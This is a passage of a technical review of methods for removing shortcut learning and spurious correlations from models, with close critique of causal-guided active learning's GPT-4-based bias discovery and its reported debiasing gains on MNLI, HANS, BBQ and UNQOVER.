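Recording which laboratory produced each example may take little effort, but the shortcuts' links to the answer must also differ between environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses data with linear relations and normally distributed variables, and uses a number, γ, to measure how much the shortcuts shift between environments. In the paper's main model, if the links are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the causal features. If the differences cover every shortcut direction, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it.

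Their general guarantee also requires at least one more environment than there are independent shortcut dimensions, so 16 dimensions require 17 environments. Fewer can suffice when the shortcuts have a simpler structure. In experiments on synthetic data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features found from 20 to 100 percent. Increasing the sample size tenfold raised it from 70 to 100 percent. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

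Finding the cause can also require too much computation. Checking every possible set of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method, but the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features. The team proves that, if a related problem is as hard as assumed, there are cases where exhaustive search would find the cause but no efficient algorithm could.

Stability across environments does not by itself establish causation. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that two of its assumptions are both necessary. Without one, a stable set of features can omit some causes, and without the other, it can include effects of the answer. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also has to rule out the case where shortcuts exactly compensate for causes the model leaves out.

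### Time, place and other recorded information

Even when nobody has defined environments, a dataset may record the time or place of each example. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses such auxiliary information to construct environments. One part of the method searches for the way of dividing the data by the auxiliary variable that makes the model's current features least stable. The other part adjusts the features to be predictive and stable under that division.

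This works under two conditions, which Lin and colleagues prove are necessary and sufficient, given some further assumptions. First, once the causal features are known, a division based on the auxiliary variable must not add any information about the answer. Second, for each shortcut, at least one such division must change the shortcut's link to the answer. A program that divides the examples freely, without an auxiliary variable, violates the first condition. In the two-feature example, it could separate the examples where A matches the answer from the rest, which would make the true cause look unstable.

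The task was to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the shortcut. ZIN did not use the gender labels, but it could use other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one of these annotations, its worst accuracy across the test environments was 47.6 percent, the same as for ordinary training. This rose to 63.5 percent with four annotations and 67.3 percent with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0 percent.

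To use an auxiliary variable, someone must understand how it relates to the answer. Lin and colleagues tried two kinds of auxiliary information when classifying land cover from satellite data, training outside Africa and testing on African locations. Ordinary training gave 58.3 percent accuracy, compared with 66.1 percent using latitude and longitude and 62.5 percent using climate variables. They attribute the smaller gain from climate variables to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which breaks the first condition.

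### Assumptions about what a model learns first

Methods such as Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice can train a model without environments or auxiliary variables because they assume that a network learns the shortcut before the cause. GALA, Chen and colleagues' method for graphs, also begins by training an ordinary network, called the assistant. GALA then divides the training graphs into those the assistant classifies correctly and those it gets wrong, and looks for the part that graphs of the same class share across the two groups.

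In the two-feature example, this works if the assistant relies on B. B then matches in every example of the first group and none of the second, while A matches in 90 percent of both, so A is the stable feature. If the assistant relies on A, the same procedure selects B. Chen and colleagues argue that GALA also works when the cause is stronger, because the assistant then learns both features. But their proof requires groups that differ in how the shortcut is linked to the class, and pooled data cannot show whether the assistant has produced such groups.

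GALA nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. On the three-class graphs with a shortcut strength of 0.9, it scored 76.4 and 72.5 percent, about 25 and 30 points more than ordinary training. On eight datasets that were more realistic, it averaged 73.6, compared with 65.8 for ordinary training. Most of that difference comes from one dataset of coloured digits. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 2 points.

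These experiments also gave the researchers information that the pooled training data lacked. In the validation data they used to choose between models, the shortcut was about 0.2 weaker than in training for the three-class graphs, and the link between colour and class was reversed for the coloured digits. Such a validation set is in effect another environment, and it can reveal which feature is unstable. The researchers tested the other methods on the same datasets, so the comparison still favours GALA, but it does not show that pooled data are enough.

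### Human feedback on explanations

Background knowledge can also break the tie, whether it comes from a person or, as in causal-guided active learning, from a language model. Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, have an annotator correct a network's explanations. Their method, XIGL, calculates for each node j a gradient sⱼ, which indicates how strongly a small change in the node's features would affect the network's output. The annotator marks each node as relevant (eⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (eⱼ = 0), and training adds this penalty to the usual classification loss:

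L_e = Σⱼ (1 − eⱼ)sⱼ² / Σⱼ sⱼ²

The penalty is the irrelevant nodes' share of the total squared gradient. It is zero if the output depends only on relevant nodes. Unlike the losses of causal attention learning, it distinguishes a cause from a shortcut, because the annotator has marked which nodes are relevant.

Annotating every graph would take a lot of work, so XIGL selects a limited number in rounds. Younesian and colleagues compared random selection with three other strategies: choosing the graphs whose class the network predicts least confidently, those whose explanation is spread most evenly over the nodes, or those whose explanation is most concentrated. They tried the last because a network may quickly learn a simple shortcut and make confident predictions from it.

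They tested four types of graph neural network on two datasets with planted shortcuts. One has 1,000 random graphs, 700 of them for training, in which one of two small patterns determines the class. In the training graphs, extra purple or cyan nodes also indicate the class. The other consists of handwritten digits converted to graphs, with patches whose colour indicates the digit only during training.

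With annotations for all the training graphs, the four networks' accuracy on the random graphs rose from 51–60 percent to 71–74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All four improved, but the standard deviations over five runs were 18 to 21 points, so the individual gains are uncertain. On the digits, three of the four improved. The largest gain there, from 0.2 to 33.4 percent for GIN, is hard to interpret because it started far below the roughly 10 percent that guessing should give.

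The evidence that careful selection reduces the annotation needed is weaker. With 110 annotated random graphs, accuracy ranged from 50 to 73 percent depending on the network and the strategy, with standard deviations as high as 27 points. On the random graphs, choosing those with the most concentrated explanations did worse than random selection for three of the four networks, although Younesian and colleagues consider it the most consistent strategy. Random selection was the best strategy for GIN on both datasets.

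The corrections in these experiments came from the known patterns in the data, not from people, so they were always right. Younesian and colleagues suggest that real annotators could recognise an obvious shortcut without knowing the true cause. That is plausible for a coloured patch beside a digit, but less so for a molecule whose relevant atoms are unknown. The explanation can also mislead the annotator. If the gradients do not reflect how the network reaches its answer, correcting them may not stop the network from using the shortcut.

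## How causal-guided active learning describes a bias in words

In causal-guided active learning, Du and colleagues use GPT-4 for bias induction, which means inferring a general description of a biased feature from a set of examples. GPT-4's role is comparable to that of the annotator in XIGL, who corrects a network's explanations. The method is named after active learning, in which a program selects the most informative examples and sends them to an outside source, usually a person, for labeling. Here GPT-4 is the outside source, and it provides a description instead of labels.

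### Why a shared representation can point to a bias

Du and colleagues treat every task as continuing a text. X is the text so far and Y is what follows, which in a classification task is the answer. In any dataset, Y depends on the meaning of X and also on biased features of X that happen to accompany certain continuations. In their example, "The physician hired the secretary because" is more likely in ordinary text to continue with "he was overwhelmed with clients" than with "she", although nothing in the sentence indicates the physician's gender. A model trained to predict the next words learns both relationships because both reduce its errors.

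Du and colleagues assume that only the link between a text's meaning and its correct answer holds in every dataset. A model represents each text internally as a vector of numbers, called a hidden state. If two texts have nearly the same hidden state, and the states mainly capture meaning, the texts should mean much the same thing and have the same correct answer. If the correct answers differ, the states must have captured something else that the texts share, and Du and colleagues infer that this is a bias. They also assume that such pairs exist, because in a large enough dataset most examples should share a biased feature with another example that has a different meaning.

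The inference fails if the answers are noisy. In the two-feature data from the discussion of environments, the causal feature A matches the answer in only 90 percent of examples. A model that sensibly relied on A alone would have similar representations for two examples with the same value of A, but noise would have changed one of the answers in some of these pairs. By the reasoning above, A would then look like the bias. Real datasets contain such noise because annotators disagree and make mistakes. Someone therefore still has to know what should determine the answer, and Du and colleagues put that knowledge into their instructions to GPT-4.

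### Selecting the pairs

Write Hᵢ for the model's hidden state on example i, Yᵢ for the correct answer and Ŷᵢ for the model's output. Two examples i and j form a counterexample pair if the model represents them almost identically although their correct answers differ:

S(Hᵢ, Hⱼ) > τ and Sim(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) < α

S measures the similarity of two hidden states, Sim measures the similarity of two answers, and τ and α are thresholds. Du and colleagues use the top layer's vector at the last input token as the hidden state. The model computes the next token from this vector. S is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Sim is 1 if the two answers are identical strings and 0 otherwise, so any threshold between 0 and 1 has the same effect.

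Du and colleagues consider a sample of about 20,000 examples large enough. It contains almost 200 million possible pairs, so they use three more criteria to narrow the selection.

The predictive criterion requires the model to answer at least one of the two examples correctly:

Sim(Ŷᵢ, Yᵢ) > β or Sim(Ŷⱼ, Yⱼ) > β

It removes pairs that are so difficult or ambiguous that the model may have captured nothing useful in either text, whether meaning or bias.

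The influential criterion requires a clear mistake on one example, here j:

p̂ⱼ < τₚ and Sim(Ŷⱼ, Yⱼ) < α

where p̂ⱼ is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. This removes near misses, in which the model gave the wrong answer but considered the right one fairly likely. Du and colleagues reason that the lower this probability is, the more the bias has interfered.

The typical criterion requires the same output for both examples:

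Sim(Ŷᵢ, Ŷⱼ) > β

If the outputs differ, a bias may have affected the two examples in different ways, which would make it hard to summarise.

With exact matching, these criteria overlap a good deal. The two correct answers differ but the model's outputs agree, so at most one output can be right, and the predictive criterion requires at least one to be right. Every selected pair therefore has one right and one wrong output, and the wrong output is the correct answer to the other example. The influential criterion adds only the limit on probability. In effect, the program selects confident mistakes on examples whose hidden states resemble those of examples where the same answer was correct.

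### A pair from MNLI

Du and colleagues illustrate the selection with two MNLI examples that they gave to llama2-13B-chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The first premise gives a sewing speed of "thirteen to sixteen or more inches a second" and the hypothesis is "it's possible to seam more than 13 inches a second", so the correct answer is "entailment". The second premise is "that was robert frost" and the hypothesis is "robert frost was a poet". The correct answer is "neutral" because the premise doesn't mention his profession. The model answered "entailment" both times.

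The paper doesn't give the similarity or the probability for this pair, so the table uses invented values for them and for the thresholds (τ = 0.90, τₚ = 0.10, α = β = 0.5).

| Requirement | Seam and Frost examples | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states similar | Cosine similarity 0.92 (invented) | Yes, above 0.90 |
| Correct answers different | "Entailment" and "neutral", so Sim = 0 | Yes |
| Predictive: one output correct | Seam example correct | Yes |
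| Influential: a clear mistake | Frost example wrong, "neutral" at 0.05 (invented) | Yes, below 0.10 |
| Typical: same output | "Entailment" twice, so Sim = 1 | Yes |

Small changes in the model's output would exclude the pair. If the model had answered "contradiction" to both examples, the pair would have failed the predictive criterion. If the model had given "neutral" a probability of 0.30 for the Frost example, its mistake would have been too uncertain for the influential criterion. If it had answered "contradiction" only to the Frost example, the pair would have failed the typical criterion.

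With GPT-4, Du and colleagues conclude from pairs like this one that the model answers "entailment" when the premise and hypothesis share many words. The Frost example fits this only loosely. Three of the five words in its hypothesis occur in the premise, while the rule that McCoy and colleagues tested requires all of them to. In the seam example, seven of the ten hypothesis words occur in the premise, or nine if "it's" matches "it is" and "13" matches "thirteen".

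The model may also have answered "entailment" because it had learned that Robert Frost was a poet. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) call this tendency attestation bias in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They first asked three language models whether each hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. The models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had judged the hypothesis true. To rule out coincidence, the researchers also replaced the main phrase of each premise with a random one, for example pairing "George Bush resided in Texas" with the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The hypothesis then rarely follows from the premise but is just as familiar. They also found that the models used names to retrieve what they had memorised, which would be consistent with the Robert Frost example. They did not test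 llama2-13B-chat, but one of the models they tested, LLaMA-65B, belongs to the previous generation of the same family.

A counterfactual variation, a copy of the example with only one feature changed, could help separate the two explanations. Replacing "robert frost" with an invented name in both sentences would keep the word overlap the same, but the model would have no memory of the person. If the model's answer then changed to "neutral", that would favour attestation over overlap. The selection does not include this step, and all five requirements are met under either explanation.

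### From hidden states to clusters

A dataset can contain several biases, so Du and colleagues sort the pairs before showing them to GPT-4. They compare the two hidden states position by position and keep only what agrees. For position k, the bias vector b has the value

bₖ = (Hᵢₖ + Hⱼₖ) / 2, if |Hᵢₖ − Hⱼₖ| / |Hᵢₖ + Hⱼₖ| < μ

and otherwise bₖ = 0. The displayed formula in the paper omits the absolute value in the denominator, but the accompanying text includes it. Without it, any two negative numbers would count as similar.

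Suppose the hidden states had only four positions, with (2.00, −1.00, 0.50, 3.00) for the seam example and (2.10, −0.95, −0.20, 1.50) for the Frost example. Their cosine similarity is the 0.92 used in the table. The relative differences are 0.02, 0.03, 2.33 and 0.33. With μ = 0.05, only the first two positions count as similar, so the bias vector is (2.05, −0.975, 0, 0). The real states have 5,120 positions. Du and colleagues set μ low enough that only about 15 percent of positions pass on MNLI, because they want the vector to contain as little as possible besides the bias.

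Du and colleagues then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the bias vectors vary most. They keep the first two, so each pair's vector becomes a point on a plane. They reduce the dimensions because distances between points are harder to tell apart in high dimensions, which makes clustering less reliable. The two components account for over 96 percent of the variance, and they regard the rest as mainly noise.

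DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, groups points that lie in dense regions of this plane. It does not require the number of clusters to be set in advance, and it leaves isolated points out of the clusters. Some of these outliers are pairs that pass every criterion but contain no obvious bias. In one, the premise is that "nothing remains except the foundations" and the hypothesis is that the rest was destroyed centuries ago. The model answered "entailment" when the correct answer was "neutral". It may simply have failed to account for the lack of a date for the destruction in the premise. Du and colleagues could find no meaningful bias in this pair.

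### What else two hidden states can share

The clusters are informative only if their top-layer states are similar because of a bias, but states can also be similar for less interesting reasons, such as the model being about to give the same answer. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained small language models on children's stories and measured the top-layer states used to predict the next token. As they increased model size and training, states that preceded the same token drew closer together, relative to the distance between states that preceded different tokens. Their largest model had 205 million parameters, so the effect may differ in one with 13 billion. Still, the typical criterion accepts only pairs with identical outputs, so their top-layer states should be somewhat similar whatever led to those outputs.

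Shared features of the text might be easier to find in an earlier layer. *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (2025) reports that middle-to-late layers are often more useful than the final one for classifying texts, and attributes this to the final layer being specialised for producing the next token.

The prompt may also contribute to the similarity, because every MNLI example goes into the same template. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined last-token states in LLaMA-3-8B. For factual questions the model could recall something about, the average similarity between states fell to about 0.2 by layer 25. When little information about the subject reached the last token, the states stayed in a separate cluster, which the paper attributes to the template's shared features. A high cosine similarity may therefore sometimes mean that little information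 from either text reached the last token.

Cosine similarity can also depend on very few positions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, removed the three most influential of the 768 positions in GPT-2's final layer. Similarities computed from the other 765 explained only 23 percent of the variation in the original similarities. Newer models also have positions with extreme values. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found 12 in the last layer of Llama-3-8B that were extreme for most inputs. These mainly help the model predict frequent words such as "in" and "and", so they have little to do with what a text is about. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each position before comparing states, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Du and colleagues compute the cosine without standardising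 the states.

Extreme positions could even produce clusters by themselves. In an invented example, one position has a value near 40 in every hidden state, and μ is 0.05. For a pair with the values 40 and 42, the relative difference is 0.02, so the bias vector contains 41 at that position. For a pair with 40 and 46, the relative difference is 0.07, so it contains 0. A modest difference between the pairs therefore becomes a very large one. Two such positions could account for most of the variance and split the points into four groups, none of which need correspond to a bias. Neither study of extreme positions included llama2-13B-chat, but the 96 percent figure would fit this explanation as well as it fits Du and colleagues' view that the other components are noise. Checking whether the clusters remain after standardisation would help to decide between the two explanations.

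### The instructions to GPT-4

Du and colleagues take at most 500 pairs from each cluster and give them to GPT-4 in groups of five to keep each prompt short. A cluster of 500 pairs produces 100 descriptions. In each prompt, they explain the task, include the correct and predicted answers, and mark which example in each pair the model got wrong.

In the prompt for Chatbot Arena, Du and colleagues tell GPT-4 that the model "captures the same type of bias" in all these pairs and relies mainly on it. GPT-4 has to list the features the model might have used, find what they have in common across the pairs, and decide which single similarity led to the predictions. It then has to write an instruction of the form "X is not related to Y". The prompt gives the example that race is not related to whether a crime is committed, which they replace where it might give away the bias.

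A further prompt asks GPT-4 to reduce the resulting sentences to the most common ones, three at most. If every sentence names a different feature, GPT-4 may answer "no". This is the only point where the prompts allow for the absence of a bias. No separate program counts the sentences, so the final list depends on GPT-4's judgment of which ones mean the same thing and how often each idea occurs.

In the Chatbot Arena prompt, Du and colleagues also tell GPT-4 to leave out how effectively the responses answer the question, because that feature is supposed to determine the verdict. This tells GPT-4 what the cause is, which the pairs alone could not establish. It requires little human knowledge compared with a bias label for every example. That knowledge is easy to supply for comparing responses, but it would be harder to supply for a task in which experts disagree about what should count.

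### Biases that the procedure misses

Each pair needs a mistake by the model, so a biased feature that never leads the model to a wrong answer in the dataset cannot produce a pair. The method can therefore find fewer pairs when a shortcut is more reliable. McCoy and colleagues' overlap rule has so few exceptions in MNLI that a random sample of 20,000 examples would contain about 13, and the method could select only those that the model answered wrongly with enough confidence. The looser kind of overlap in the Frost example has more exceptions, so it is easier to find.

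A model's biased answers also don't count as mistakes if the people who provided the reference answers had the same bias. In a Chatbot Arena pair that Du and colleagues use as an illustration, one question asks where the band Nirvana was formed. The shorter response correctly names Aberdeen, Washington, in 1987. The longer one gives Seattle in 1985 and lists Kurt Cobain twice among the members. The human verdict and the model both favoured the longer response, so this is the example in the pair that the model is counted as getting right. If voters always preferred the longer response, a model that did the same would have no mistakes counted against it, and the procedure would find no preference for length.

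Labelling errors can create pairs where there is no bias. If an annotator has mislabelled an example, a good model will give the labelled answer a low probability, which is what the influential criterion selects for. A few such examples could matter, because the descriptions are based on few wrong answers. Du and colleagues adjust τ and τₚ to obtain between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs from 30 to 70 wrongly answered examples, so each wrong answer appears in about 140 to 1,000 pairs on average.

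This repetition makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the Frost example appears in several hundred pairs, its hidden state contributes to all of their bias vectors, so many of these pairs may end up in the same cluster. GPT-4 could then describe the same mistake repeatedly, and that description would rank among the most frequent. If 30 to 70 wrong answers were divided among five clusters, with none in more than one, each cluster would contain an average of 6 to 14. Counting how many different wrong answers support a description would be more informative than counting pairs.

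The typical criterion excludes biases that lead to a different answer each time. Suppose a model is asked to name a person and always picks the last one mentioned in the text. Few of the names would match, so the criterion would exclude most of the pairs. Multiple-choice questions avoid this because every output is a letter, but the same letter can stand for different answers. In a pair from BBQ, the stereotype dataset, the model chose option B for both examples. B was the family of Roberto Mendez in one and the family of Khalid al-Zoubi in the other.

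The description for this BBQ pair is "occupational status". This fits the example the model got wrong, where Mendez is a farm worker, al-Zoubi is a pharmacist, and the model assumed without evidence that the pharmacist's family could buy a home without government help. In the other example both men are farm workers, so occupation could not have led the model to choose one over the other. The text gives the answer by mentioning that the Mendez family uses housing vouchers. A preference for option B would explain both outputs, although this one pair can't show that the model had such a preference.

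GPT-4 has no good way to report such a problem, because the prompt states that one shared bias explains all five pairs. In the Chatbot Arena pair with the Nirvana question, the model preferred the longer response both times, but the longer response was also the second one both times, and GPT-4 has to pick one explanation for the group. It also gets no ordinary examples, so it can't check whether a feature is more common in the selected pairs than in the rest of the dataset. If it learned in training that language models tend to favour long responses, it could name length repeatedly on weak evidence, and the condensing step would count the repetition as support.

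The procedure also can't search for biases in closed models, as Du and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs the hidden states and the probability of the correct answer. GPT-4 can describe another model's biases but can't be the model under study. Du and colleagues did prompt GPT-4 with bias descriptions derived from llama2-13B-chat. They reasoned that models trained on overlapping text probably share biases, but this approach would miss any bias found only in GPT-4.

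### Using the result in a prompt

Du and colleagues change the prompt rather than retrain the model. They add either the descriptions or some of the examples that the model got wrong.

To use the descriptions, the method appends sentences to the prompt in the form GPT-4 produced, such as a statement that the length of a response is not related to its correctness. It uses only two descriptions, both from the cluster with the most pairs. Adding more could lower accuracy, even when each one helped on its own. The prompt therefore leaves out most of what the method discovers, and Sun and colleagues later cited the limits of suppressing biases through prompts as a reason to develop a different approach.

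For BBQ and UNQOVER, the plain sentence worked less well than a longer instruction that Du and colleagues adapted from earlier work on known stereotypes. They insert the discovered biases into a request to treat people equally, and tell the model to choose the "unknown" option when it doesn't have enough information. The advice about choosing "unknown" would apply whatever biases the procedure had found.

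The other approach puts wrongly answered examples into the prompt with their correct answers, followed by a note not to use biased information. Du and colleagues call these counterfactual examples because relying on the bias gives the wrong answer for them, although it gives the right one for most of the dataset. The Frost example would appear with the answer "neutral", to show the model a case where overlapping words do not mean entailment. For a fair comparison with ordinary example prompts, Du and colleagues use the same number of examples and put the correct answers in the same order.

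This approach needs neither the clusters nor GPT-4, so a mistaken description cannot affect it. But a mislabelled example can still affect the approach, because the prompt would present a wrong answer as correct.

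## What causal-guided active learning found, and how strong the evidence is

Du and colleagues checked GPT-4's descriptions by telling a model in its prompt that the described features were irrelevant, then measuring whether its accuracy rose. Accuracy usually rose, but the largest gain came mostly from an instruction that other researchers had written before the search, and several of the smaller gains are no bigger than the effect of rewording a prompt.

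### The biases on the list

The descriptions come from a search with llama2-13B-chat, called Llama 2 from here on.

| Dataset | Biases known from earlier work | Biases presented as unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Position, verbosity and format of a response | "Length or complexity of a response"; specific details or a confident tone |
| MNLI | Lexical overlap between premise and hypothesis | Speculative language in the hypothesis |
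| BBQ | Seven of the nine types of stereotype | None |

Du and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found the position, verbosity and format biases separately. Causal-guided active learning identified all three from one dataset, with no list of candidate biases in its instructions, which is a reasonable success.

The claim to have found new biases is weaker. "Length or complexity of a response" is close to verbosity. Du and colleagues illustrate it with the pair that contains the Nirvana question, and explain that the model rates longer responses more highly. Zheng and colleagues had already demonstrated that preference with their padded lists. Complexity might be a separate bias, but longer responses tend to be more complex, and no experiment separates the two.

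The description combines specific details with a confident tone, but only the tone is a poor reason to prefer a response. Someone who asks where a band formed wants a specific detail, so telling a judge to disregard such details could make its judgments worse.

Speculative language, such as "should", "perhaps" and "possibly", raises a similar problem. These words may appear more often with one answer than with the others in MNLI, but they also change what a sentence means. "The shop opens on most Sundays" supports "the shop is possibly open this Sunday" but not "the shop is open this Sunday". A model that ignored "possibly" would lose information it needs. Du and colleagues report that Llama 2 improved when they told it not to use such patterns, but they give no separate figure for speculative language. In a later search with Llama 3.1 8B, Sun and colleagues again list lexical overlap among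 the features they found, but not speculative language.

The count of seven stereotypes in BBQ is generous. Gender, sexual orientation and religion all depend on a single description, "cultural association of a name". A name can suggest gender or religion but reveals little about sexual orientation, and the phrase fits ethnicity better than any of the three. Stereotypes are also easy to find in BBQ because every question presents two people from different social groups. Every pair of examples given to GPT-4 therefore contains a social attribute, whether or not the model being studied relied on it. In the pair about two families looking for a house, GPT-4 named occupation even though both men in one of the examples were farm workers.

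### Accuracy before and after

In a stricter test, Du and colleagues also tried the biases from Chatbot Arena on MT-Bench, and those from MNLI on HANS. A model that had merely adapted to the dataset used for the search probably would not do better on the other one. They also repeated the experiments with vicuna-13B-v1.5, another open chatbot, and prompted GPT-4 with the biases found in Llama 2.

The table gives accuracy in percent before and after debiasing. For Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, accuracy means agreement with the majority of human voters. "With examples" means the prompt contained worked examples, which were ordinary ones for the "before" figure and ones the model had answered wrongly for the "after" figure.

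| Dataset | Llama 2 | Llama 2, with examples | Vicuna | Vicuna, with examples | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 38.9 → 40.5 | 40.4 → 41.6 | 35.2 → 39.9 | 37.3 → 39.8 | 57.4 → 58.9 |
| MT-Bench | 34.5 → 43.3 | 46.9 → 49.8 | 43.8 → 50.0 | 46.9 → 49.4 | 65.3 → 66.2 |
| MNLI | 65.9 → 67.4 | 66.1 → 64.1 | 66.7 → 69.8 | 71.0 → 69.5 | 80.1 → 82.4 |
| HANS | 52.9 → 55.5 | 53.1 → 59.3 | 38.3 → 57.1 | 62.5 → 63.7 | 65.1 → 67.8 |
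| BBQ | 47.6 → 51.5 | 49.5 → 53.5 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 59.7 → 65.5 | 90.7 → 87.0 |
| UNQOVER | 23.4 → 60.3 | 23.1 → 32.3 | 33.3 → 35.3 | 48.9 → 58.5 | 88.9 → 98.7 |

For the two open models, 22 of the 24 comparisons show a gain. This is unlikely to be pure chance, but it does not show that the descriptions caused the gains. When Llama 2 judges responses, it chooses the first, the second or a tie, so random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. On MT-Bench, its agreement with people started barely above that, at 34.5 percent. The descriptions raised it to 43.3 percent, but three ordinary examples of good judgments, with no mention of bias, raised it to 46.9 percent. A model that is nearly guessing can apparently benefit from many kinds of help. MT-Bench is also small, and Du and colleagues had removed all responses by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, which they considered too strong for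 these judges. They give no margins of error.

Vicuna's 18.8-point gain on HANS has a similar weakness. The overlap rule is right on half of the pairs, so a model that always followed it would score 50 percent. Vicuna started at 38.3 percent, so something besides the overlap rule was also causing errors. Part of the gain probably came from fixing that other problem. Ordinary examples again helped more than the descriptions did, raising accuracy to 62.5 percent.

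Du and colleagues also compared the discovered descriptions with remedies people had designed for known biases. For Llama 2, a handwritten warning about overlap gave 67.2 percent on MNLI and 55.0 on HANS, compared with 67.4 and 55.5 for the discovered descriptions. Swapping the order of the responses gave 42.7 percent on Chatbot Arena and 41.2 on MT-Bench, compared with 40.5 and 43.3 for the discovered descriptions. Matching an expert's prompt without needing the expert is useful, and was much of the method's purpose. But these comparisons give little sign that the search found anything important that people had missed.

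Both losses in the open models occur on MNLI when the prompts include examples. Because the overlap rule is usually right in MNLI, a model that stops using it may well lose accuracy there and gain it on HANS. Llama 2 lost 2.0 points on MNLI and gained 6.2 on HANS. This result supports the selection of examples but not the descriptions, which these prompts don't include. A comparison with wrongly answered examples chosen at random would show whether the search for pairs contributed anything beyond collecting mistakes.

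GPT-4's results are mixed. The gains on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are 1.5 and 0.9 points, small enough to be noise. On the other four datasets, Du and colleagues used random samples of 3,000 examples, and the 3.7-point fall on BBQ is too large to explain by sampling alone. They take the improvement in most cases as evidence that different models share biases. However, GPT-4's score fell on BBQ and rose on UNQOVER, although both test for stereotypes.

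### The instruction to choose "unknown"

For BBQ and UNQOVER, Du and colleagues replaced the method's short template ("X is not related to Y") with a longer one from earlier work on stereotypes. The longer template includes the advice to choose "unknown", and they replaced its original list of groups with the discovered biases. The results for Llama 2 show how much the change mattered.

| Prompt | BBQ | UNQOVER |
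|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 47.6 | 23.4 |
| Short template, discovered biases | 50.2 | 26.3 |
| Long template, groups listed by people | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Long template, discovered biases | 51.5 | 60.3 |

In the method's own template, the discovered biases raised accuracy on UNQOVER by about 3 points. The gain may be only 2 points, because Du and colleagues give the starting accuracy as 23.4 percent in one table and 24.4 percent in another. The long template reached 59.4 percent without the discovered biases and 60.3 percent with them, so almost all of the long template's improvement came from wording that people had written.

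All of UNQOVER's questions are unanswerable, so a model could score 100 percent by always choosing "unknown" without reading them. This strategy works less well on BBQ because half of its questions have an answer in the text.

*DeCAP* (Bae, Choi and Lee, 2025) tested the long template with the original list of groups and reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of BBQ question. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 4.9 to 80.6 percent on the unanswerable questions but fell from 75.5 to 24.1 percent on the answerable ones. All eight models in the study improved on the first kind and got worse on the second, though not always by as much. Llama 2's overall accuracy still rose from 40.2 to 52.3 percent, which hides the loss on answerable questions. Du and colleagues report only overall accuracy on BBQ, so their gain of 3.9 points could conceal a similar loss.

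This would also explain why GPT-4 improved on UNQOVER and got worse on BBQ. If the template made it choose "unknown" more often, it would gain wherever that is the right answer and lose on questions it had previously answered correctly with a different answer. GPT-4 already scored 90.7 percent on BBQ, so it had far more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix.

Bae and colleagues come close to testing whether naming the groups matters. In one version of their method, a program first estimates whether a question is answerable. If it seems unanswerable, the prompt advises the model to choose "unknown" but names no groups. Otherwise, the prompt asks for the right answer. Llama 2 scored 77.5 percent on UNQOVER with this version, compared with 74.0 percent with the long template and its list of groups. This version did better for seven of the eight models. The sorting program complicates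 the comparison, but on UNQOVER it could only lower the score, by withholding the advice from some questions that needed it. The list of groups, the one part of the template that causal-guided active learning replaces, seems to have contributed little.

The examples may have worked much as the template did. In the tests by Bae and colleagues, Llama 2 got 95 percent of the unanswerable BBQ questions wrong and about 25 percent of the answerable ones, so roughly four out of five of its mistakes were on questions where "unknown" was correct. A prompt built from such mistakes would mostly demonstrate choosing "unknown". Keeping the correct answers in the same order as in the ordinary prompts controls for the letters A, B and C, but not for which option says "unknown".

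Even changes unrelated to bias can affect these scores. Bae and colleagues asked the BBQ questions with three plain versions of the instructions, which differed mainly in whether they mentioned multiple choice and asked for a single letter. Llama 2's accuracy ranged from 35.8 to 45.5 percent. That difference of nearly 10 points is more than twice the gain Du and colleagues report for BBQ.

### A rerun on six models

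*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared its own debiasing method with causal-guided active learning on six open models. Two of these models were also in the original study, and their results without examples in the prompt are informative.

| Model and dataset | Original study | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, BBQ | 47.6 → 51.5 | 48.6 → 51.3 |
| Llama 2, UNQOVER | 23.4 → 60.3 | 34.0 → 60.3 |
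| Vicuna-13B, BBQ | 47.9 → 48.5 | 63.7 → 48.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, UNQOVER | 33.3 → 35.3 | 41.4 → 35.3 |

The original study and the rerun agree to within half a point on scores after debiasing, but their scores before debiasing differ by up to 16 points, which determines whether the method appears to help. On BBQ, Vicuna gained 0.6 points in the original study and lost 15.7 in the rerun, although it ended at almost the same accuracy. The most likely reason is that the two teams worded the plain prompt differently. A gain measured against one plain prompt is therefore weak evidence that a bias description is true.

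When the six models were given no examples, accuracy on BBQ rose for three and fell for three, while accuracy on UNQOVER rose for five. Llama 3 8B changed the most, with its accuracy falling from 71.0 to 55.5 percent on BBQ and rising from 20.8 to 99.8 percent on UNQOVER. A model that answered "unknown" to every question would score 50 percent on BBQ and 100 percent on UNQOVER, so Llama 3 came close to doing that.

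The usual measure of stereotyping does not catch this behaviour. For BBQ's unanswerable questions, the bias score is

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2b/n − 1)

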